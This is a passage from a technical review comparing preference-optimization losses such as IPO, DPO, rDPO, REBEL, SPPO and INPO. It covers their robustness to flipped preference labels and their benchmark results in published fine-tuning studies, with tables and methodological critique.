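With unlimited data, uniform flips should make IPO behave as if β were β/(1 − 2ε). The most useful published numbers come from *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets. UltraFeedback Binarized and Alpaca Comparison contain chat responses ranked by GPT-4's scores, while TL;DR has human labels. GPT-4 judged the trained models against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for chat and against the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR.

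The table gives win rates in percent at the three flip rates. The last column is for rDPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate.

| Model and dataset | IPO at 0 / 20 / 40% | DPO at 0 / 20 / 40% | rDPO at 0 / 20 / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 88.5 / 87.3 / 82.9 | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 68.7 / 64.6 / 61.7 | 69.8 / 68.3 / 65.8 | 68.5 / 67.8 / 66.3 |
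| Mistral, TL;DR | 62.0 / 57.0 / 45.2 | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 59.8 / 55.4 / 50.1 | 60.5 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 57.8 / 57.0 / 55.9 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 51.8 / 50.6 / 49.6 | 51.1 / 46.1 / 44.7 | 49.8 / 50.2 / 49.9 |
| Llama, TL;DR | 54.2 / 50.8 / 51.6 | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 | 54.8 / 49.0 / 46.0 |

When the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, IPO's score fell by 7.3 points on average and DPO's by about 10. IPO's smaller average drop comes entirely from Llama on TL;DR, where DPO fell by 21.6 points. Over the other five rows, IPO fell slightly more than DPO (8.3 points against 7.6). Each TL;DR score is based on 500 posts, so its standard error is about 2 points. I would not conclude from this table that either loss function is more robust.

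Liang and colleagues say that corrections such as rDPO don't reliably help. With 40% of preference labels flipped, however, rDPO beat DPO in all six rows, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. With no labels flipped, it did worse than DPO in all six.

rDPO also beat IPO in five of the six rows at 40% noise, but the comparison was uneven. Liang and colleagues retuned rDPO's assumed flip rate at every noise level but kept β at its clean-data setting, chosen from only 0.1 and 0.5. Correcting for flips in IPO is equivalent to lowering β, so keeping β fixed ruled out for IPO the correction that rDPO got.

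### Whether flips acted like a larger β

IPO's falling scores fit the prediction, but they would also fit almost any other account in which wrong labels do harm. Comparing scores at the two values of β in the search, 0.1 and 0.5, would have been a sharper test. The chosen value for TL;DR was 0.5. With 40% of labels flipped, the theory for unlimited data predicts that IPO at β = 0.5 will behave like clean training at β = 2.5, and that IPO at β = 0.1 will behave like clean training at β = 0.5, the setting that worked best. If this held in the experiments, switching to β = 0.1 would have brought Mistral's score from 45.2% back to about 62%. The results table has only the score at β = 0.5.

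The table also lacks the starting models' scores, which would have helped test whether label flips only act like a larger β. If they do, they should erase the gains of training but not make the model worse than it was before.

Retuning β may not have recovered everything. Liang and colleagues tracked DPO over three epochs on TL;DR and found that, with 20% or 40% of labels flipped, it generally performed worse after the second and third epochs than after the first. That looks like memorization, and once a network has memorized flipped pairs, lowering β enlarges the mistakes too. They did not include IPO in the epoch comparison.

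Nishimori and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner example of memorization. They trained a small image network for a hundred epochs on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, using each digit's value as its reward. With the logistic loss that DPO uses, accuracy at picking the larger digit fell from 89.8% with no flipped labels to 58.3% with 40% of labels flipped. With unlimited data, the network would still have ranked the digits correctly at any flip rate below one half, so the loss of accuracy must come from the finite data or the training.

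Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested IPO on a much easier task. GPT-2 Large continued IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was close to 1 for the most positive reviews. They trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards were 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC (a method with a hinge loss), 0.88 for DPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels reached 0.99.

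IPO's reward stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 from step 200 onwards, while DPO's moved between 0.72 and 0.93. IPO's plateau could be due to its finite target, which the label flips shrink. But the comparison has no IPO run on clean labels, so we don't know how much the flips reduced its reward. It also tests only one flip rate, so it can't show how the best β changes with the flip rate.

In the same experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues also trained reward models on the flipped labels and optimized policies against them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward-model loss and 0.94 with the loss corrected for the flip rate, compared with 0.99 for PPO on clean labels. Although reward scores helped against the length bias, these results suggest that a reward model can't be relied on to filter out flipped labels without a correction.

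### Symmetric losses and later work

ROPO's headline scores come from combining its partly symmetric loss with two changes to the data. It discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses and adds new pairs in which the model's own responses lose to the original ones. With 40% flips, the full method scored 87.7% on Mistral and UltraFeedback, against 82.9% for IPO. The loss alone scored 89.2%, 87.6% and 86.3% at the three flip rates. It was barely ahead of IPO's 87.3% at 20% flips, and led by more than three points only at 40%.

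With Mistral on TL;DR, full ROPO outperformed DPO by 16 points even when no labels had been flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are noisy. ROPO's extra training pairs could also explain part of the gap, but the ablation covers only UltraFeedback, not TL;DR.

In 2025, Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), with flip rates of 0%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Their method, SymPO, replaces the DPO loss with a purely symmetric one. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, the sigmoid version of SymPO fell from 85.8% to 82.1% on HH and from 63.3% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. DPO fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on HH and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. The language-model comparison did not include a squared loss, and β was 0.1 for every method at every flip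 rate.

More surprisingly, rDPO did no better than DPO in these runs, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. At 40% flips it scored 79.7% on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback. Short training may explain this. At the first step all log-ratio gaps are zero, so the correction only multiplies every pair's gradient by the same factor. An optimizer such as Adam largely cancels that factor by rescaling gradients. The two methods diverge once the gaps have grown, but one epoch may be too short for the difference to show. The same caution applies to IPO, where β also changes only the scale of the first gradient.

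The ten random seeds in this study varied the generated responses but not the training runs, so the significance tests don't account for variation between training runs. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "Robust" from the title and claims "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods under high noise.

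In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC at increasing flip rates, averaging over ten runs. They used Anthropic's persona data on willingness to make acausal trades, which tests whether a model endorses statements typical of that attitude. They measured how often the trained policy's log-ratios ranked a new pair correctly. Uniform flips should preserve this ranking but shrink the gaps between responses, which this metric doesn't capture.

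Their theory covers all three losses after a limited number of training steps. If the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters and there are enough of them, the ranking error stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half. The gap between that flip rate and one half shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs. When the clusters overlap more, the same accuracy requires far more data. Im and Li report that accuracy in their experiments also decayed at different speeds depending on how the data were distributed. This supports the part of the prediction about order, but it does not show whether retuning β would restore the quality of generated text.

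In July 2026, Qu and colleagues proposed training a small network to decide how much each pair counts in the DPO loss. To avoid needing clean labels, they translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and train the network to choose weights that keep the policy's preference between the two responses stable. They report gains over several DPO baselines on TL;DR and HH, mostly at medium and high flip rates. Stability is a sensible signal against random flips, but I expect it to help much less against a systematic bias, because a policy that had learned to favour long answers would probably still favour them after translation.

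### What random flips leave out

Real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, which a uniform flip rate ignores. Im and Li also study labels that become less certain as the reward difference r(y) − r(y′) shrinks. They label y as preferred with probability σ((r(y) − r(y′))/ω), where a larger ω means less certain labels. For DPO with unlimited data, this is exactly equivalent to multiplying β by ω. The equivalence doesn't hold for IPO, whose average target at ω = 2 in the three-response example shrinks to 70% of its clean value for A over B but to 53% for B over C. Uniform flips have the opposite effect, rescaling IPO evenly and distorting DPO. A ranking of the two losses based on random flips might therefore not hold under other kinds of noise.

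The film-review experiment is even less like real annotation, because Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 before flipping any labels. This removed the pairs with the closest rewards, which people would disagree on most.

The "0%" condition also contains noise. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH are wrong. Independent flips combine by multiplying their factors of 1 − 2ε, so adding 40% flips to labels that are already 25% wrong gives a total flip rate of 45%. With unlimited data, the added flips multiply IPO's effective β by five regardless of the existing noise. With limited data, the existing noise matters more because little signal is left to distinguish from it.

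Random flips also don't resemble real differences of taste, because a flipped label records a preference that nobody expressed. In two of the three datasets used by Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 rather than people ranked the responses. The experimenters flipped some of these rankings, and GPT-4 then judged the results.

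## Fine-tuning comparisons of whole training methods

Most researchers train models with complete methods on ordinary data, without deliberately corrupting the labels, and compare the finished models on chatbot benchmarks. These comparisons usually change the loss function, the choice of pairs and the amount of tuning along with the regression target, so they rarely isolate the target's effect. The 2025 NVIDIA study by Sun and colleagues comes closest to doing so.

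### Changing only the target

Sun and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 chat prompts, the starting model wrote several responses and a much larger reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, scored them. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and another chosen at random. The same reward model later judged the trained policies, so responses were judged by the same standard in training and testing. Win rates are against the starting model.

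Three of the methods learned from these pairs. DPO uses only the order of the two responses. The KL version of reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) keeps DPO's loss but replaces the hard label with the preference probability that the reward difference implies. With two responses per prompt, the squared version of RPO is the reward distillation loss. The table gives win rates in percent on chat prompts like those in training and on AlpacaEval benchmark prompts.

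| Loss and target | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| KL loss, reward difference | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared loss, reward difference | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

Only the target differs between the first two rows, and the graded target brought no measurable benefit. On the 8B model, the differences are within the confidence intervals from three training runs. On the 70B model, DPO was ahead by 3.0 and 1.3 points, but each score comes from one run and has a standard error of about 1.2 points from testing on about a thousand prompts. The KL version also had an extra parameter to tune, a multiplier a on the reward difference, with values from 1 to 100. At a = 100, a reward difference of 0.1 becomes a target of 10, which is almost equivalent to a hard label in the KL loss. Lower values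 of a give softer targets, so the search could have found them if they had helped.

This result may not carry over to human labels, because the judge used for evaluation also supplied every training label, leaving no labelling errors whose effect a graded target could reduce. Reward scores did help in Fisch and colleagues' length-bias experiment, where the training pairs were misleading.

The last two rows have the same target but different losses, and the squared loss did worse by 6 to 10 points. The two losses share a minimizer at a given β/a, so the gap must come from training on limited data or from tuning. Limited data could matter because the squared loss puts more relative weight on pairs whose order is already clear. The gap could also come from tuning, since the search ranges for β/a barely overlapped. They were 0.00001 to 0.01 for the KL loss and 0.003 to 0.1 for the squared loss,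 so the KL loss could be tuned toward a much sharper policy. Running both losses at the same β/a would help separate the two explanations.

Sun and colleagues report no IPO run, so their results don't show whether reward differences improve on binary labels within a squared loss.

Several other choices mattered more than the target. With four responses per prompt, sampling fresh responses during training raised the 8B model's win rate on chat prompts from 70.2% to 78.6% for the KL loss and from 60.1% to 77.9% for the squared loss. On the 70B model with fresh samples, the squared loss reached only 78.5%, compared with 85.7% for the KL loss, and several squared-loss runs crashed. Repeating DPO for three rounds on the 8B model, with new prompts and responses, raised its win rate from 68.0% to 83.0%. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference.

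The accuracy of the scores had the largest effect. When the online KL method used a reward model fitted to the preference pairs instead of the judge's own scores, its win rate fell from 78.6% to 57.3% on the 8B model and from 85.7% to 52.9% on the 70B model. DPO trained directly on those pairs reached 70.5% and 81.7%, so a developer with only the pairs would have done much better without the reward model. Fisch and colleagues found the opposite, but their policies learned from a fixed set of responses, whereas the online policy kept generating new ones and could learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

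### REBEL against DPO and PPO

Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with an iterative version of DPO on TL;DR summaries. Both methods sample two summaries from the current policy and score them with the same reward model, but iterative DPO uses only which summary scored higher. With GPT-4 as the judge, REBEL's summaries beat human-written ones 55.1% of the time at 1.4 billion parameters and 70.2% at 2.8 billion. Iterative DPO's summaries beat them 47.2% and 63.1% of the time. These win rates are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 1.4 points.

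REBEL's lead is large, and Gao and colleagues credit its use of the reward differences. But the loss also changed from logistic to squared, and β was 0.05 for iterative DPO and 1 for REBEL. (They print the sign of the reward difference outside the logarithm in the iterative DPO loss. This is probably a misprint, because the loss would then have no lower bound for pairs with a negative sign.) Sun and colleagues did not run DPO with continuously fresh samples, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

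PPO was closer, at 51.7% and 67.4% for the two sizes. With 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1%, PPO 77.6% and RLOO, with four responses per prompt, 77.9%. The PPO and RLOO figures come from other groups' papers. REBEL's advantage at that size is mostly in time and memory. In measurements on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it needed less of both than PPO, because it trains no value network, and less than RLOO, because it generates two responses per prompt instead of four.

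A second comparison of REBEL with DPO controlled more variables. Both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained on the same responses, the best and worst of five as ranked by the reward model ArmoRM. After one round, REBEL scored 48.3% and DPO 44.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own, and adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Without the adjustment, REBEL scored 41.8% and DPO 41.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, REBEL scored 34.5% and DPO 34.0%.

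With η at 10^6 in this round, reward differences acted only as weights, so the comparison tests whether it helps to give more weight to pairs with a large score difference. Only one of these three measures suggests that it does. Two more rounds raised REBEL's length-controlled score to about 50% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts.

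### SPPO, INPO and S-SPPO

The best-known scores for self-play methods date from 2024. They measure models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GPT-4 Turbo, so they are now useful only for comparing methods within one experiment.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts over the three rounds, using PairRM, a small preference model, to estimate the win rates for SPPO. For the baselines, they replaced SPPO's loss with the DPO or IPO loss and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They tuned each method by its win rate under PairRM on held-out prompts. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 scores in percent. The starting model scored 17.11%.

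| Round | SPPO | Iterative DPO | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.79 | 23.81 | 23.78 |
| 2 | 26.89 | 24.23 | 21.08 |
| 3 | 28.53 | 22.30 | 20.06 |

The first round is the fairest comparison because all three methods learned from the starting model's responses. Their scores are within about one point of each other, which is less than the sampling error on 805 prompts. From the second round on, each method trained on its own earlier output, and the gaps widened. (In their text, Wu and colleagues give IPO's score as 25.45%, but no IPO entry in their table is above 23.78%.)

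Implementation accounts for differences of a similar size. Snorkel's released model, trained with three rounds of iterative DPO from the same starting model and with the same preference model, scored 26.39%, which is 2.2 points above Wu and colleagues' best iterative DPO result and 2.1 points below SPPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the score from 22.92% to 38.77%, but there were no DPO or IPO runs on that model for comparison.

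When SPPO estimated each win rate from two responses instead of five, its length-controlled score barely changed, but its unadjusted score fell from 31.02% to 28.22% and the model's answers became about 9% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different ranking. They started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, used an 8-billion-parameter preference model and trained for three rounds. INPO, which has a binary target, scored 42.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 32.8% for SPPO and 28.5% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard the scores were 37.8%, 29.2% and 29.6%, respectively. INPO's lead over SPPO on AlpacaEval was smaller (41.8% to 39.2%) when both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training.

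INPO and SPPO differed in much more than the regression target. Five values of β were searched for INPO, while SPPO was run from its official code. INPO chose its pairs from eight responses, whereas SPPO's published procedure samples five. INPO also fits the gap between two responses instead of fitting each response separately, and it penalizes distance from the starting model.

The penalty explains little of INPO's lead, because INPO still scored 41.6% without it. Without the penalty, INPO is IPO with the previous round's policy as the reference, which is essentially the method that finished last in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. The loss cannot be the main cause of INPO's lead, because essentially the same loss finished well ahead of SPPO in one study and well behind it in the other.

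The source of the labels is a more likely cause. INPO's score dropped from 42.6% to 37.6% when a Bradley-Terry reward model, rather than the preference model, labelled the pairs. The loss and the target for each recorded winner were the same in both cases.

S-SPPO (Chen et al., 2026) shrinks the estimated win rates when the two selected responses are similar. It followed SPPO's procedure with the same starting models, prompts, preference model and number of rounds. Its final length-controlled scores were 30.84% on Mistral-7B, against SPPO's 28.53%, and 40.95% on Llama-3-8B, against 38.77%. With a different GPT-4 Turbo judge, the Llama scores were 47.46% for S-SPPO and 44.79% for SPPO. SPPO's Llama score rose by 6 points between the two evaluations, more than twice S-SPPO's lead in either.

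The full method also adds a penalty that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses. On Llama, the penalty alone scored 45.20% and the new target alone scored 46.16%. This ablation is one of the few published tests of a changed target within a squared loss. But the figures for the unmodified method match those of SPPO's released checkpoints, which Chen and colleagues downloaded for their main comparison. The 1.4-point gain from the new target therefore seems to come from comparing their own training run with another group's, and two implementations of iterative DPO differed by more than 1.4 points.

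### Use in released models

Sun and colleagues report that NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct with RPO. The training used a reward difference as the target and the KL version of the loss, on fixed pairs of responses. They also report that NVIDIA aligned Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with RLOO. Because RLOO is equivalent to a squared loss on reward differences, this model's training resembles REBEL. Sun and colleagues recommend the KL loss, both for fixed preference data and for online training with a strong reward model.

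Gao and colleagues have released models trained with REBEL. The released SPPO checkpoints belong in a different category because their regression targets were estimated win rates.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

None of these scores measures how close a policy came to its tilted distribution. The benchmark's judge usually differs from the model that supplied the targets, and even a perfect judge would give higher scores to a policy that overshot the tilted distribution. In the three-response example at β = 2, the reward tilt earns an average reward of 3.1, while a policy that always answers A earns 4 and would win more comparisons. Scores also depend on how the submitted answers are selected. When Wu and colleagues generated 16 answers per prompt and submitted the one PairRM ranked highest, SPPO's score rose from 28.53% to 32.13% without any change to the policy.

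A better measure is the objective itself, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Call its value J(π). Since a policy falls short of the best possible J by β·KL(π‖π\*), any two policies satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi^*)=\frac{J(\pi_2)-J(\pi_1)}{\beta}.$$

The unknown log Z cancels. Gao and colleagues report both quantities needed to calculate J for their 2.8-billion-parameter summarization models. The last column below is not in their paper. It uses β = 0.05 because that was the KL penalty for both PPO and REBEL.

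| Method | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) | Reward score | KL from starting model | J at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.2 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| DPO | 53.7 | 2.40 | 64.3 | −0.82 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |
| PPO | 67.4 | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
| REBEL | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |

DPO won almost twice as often as the starting model, but by this measure it ended about 9 units of KL divergence further from the reward tilt than the starting model was. REBEL won more often than PPO, but the two are equally close to the reward tilt within the uncertainty of the scores. The calculation is rough because Gao and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 0.1, which favours likely words more strongly than the policy itself does. DPO also learned from human preferences rather than the reward model's scores, so its target policy may differ somewhat from the reward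 tilt.

Developers can also test the fit directly by sampling new pairs of responses and comparing each log-ratio gap h(y, y′) with (s(y) − s(y′))/β. The average squared difference is zero only if the policy matches the tilted distribution on the sampled responses. For a win-rate tilt, s(y) has to be estimated against new opponents, because reusing the training comparisons would repeat their errors.

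Several rounds of SPPO are meant to reach an equilibrium, not a tilted distribution, so the test is whether any other policy beats the final one under the preference model used in training. Wu and colleagues compared their models with that preference model, PairRM, as the judge. SPPO was ahead of IPO after the first two rounds, but IPO was ahead after the third. They attribute this to PairRM's bias towards length, since IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. That may explain why GPT-4 disagreed. But PairRM's preferences, including that bias, define the game SPPO was meant to solve, so the policy that scored 28.53% had not reached the game's equilibrium.
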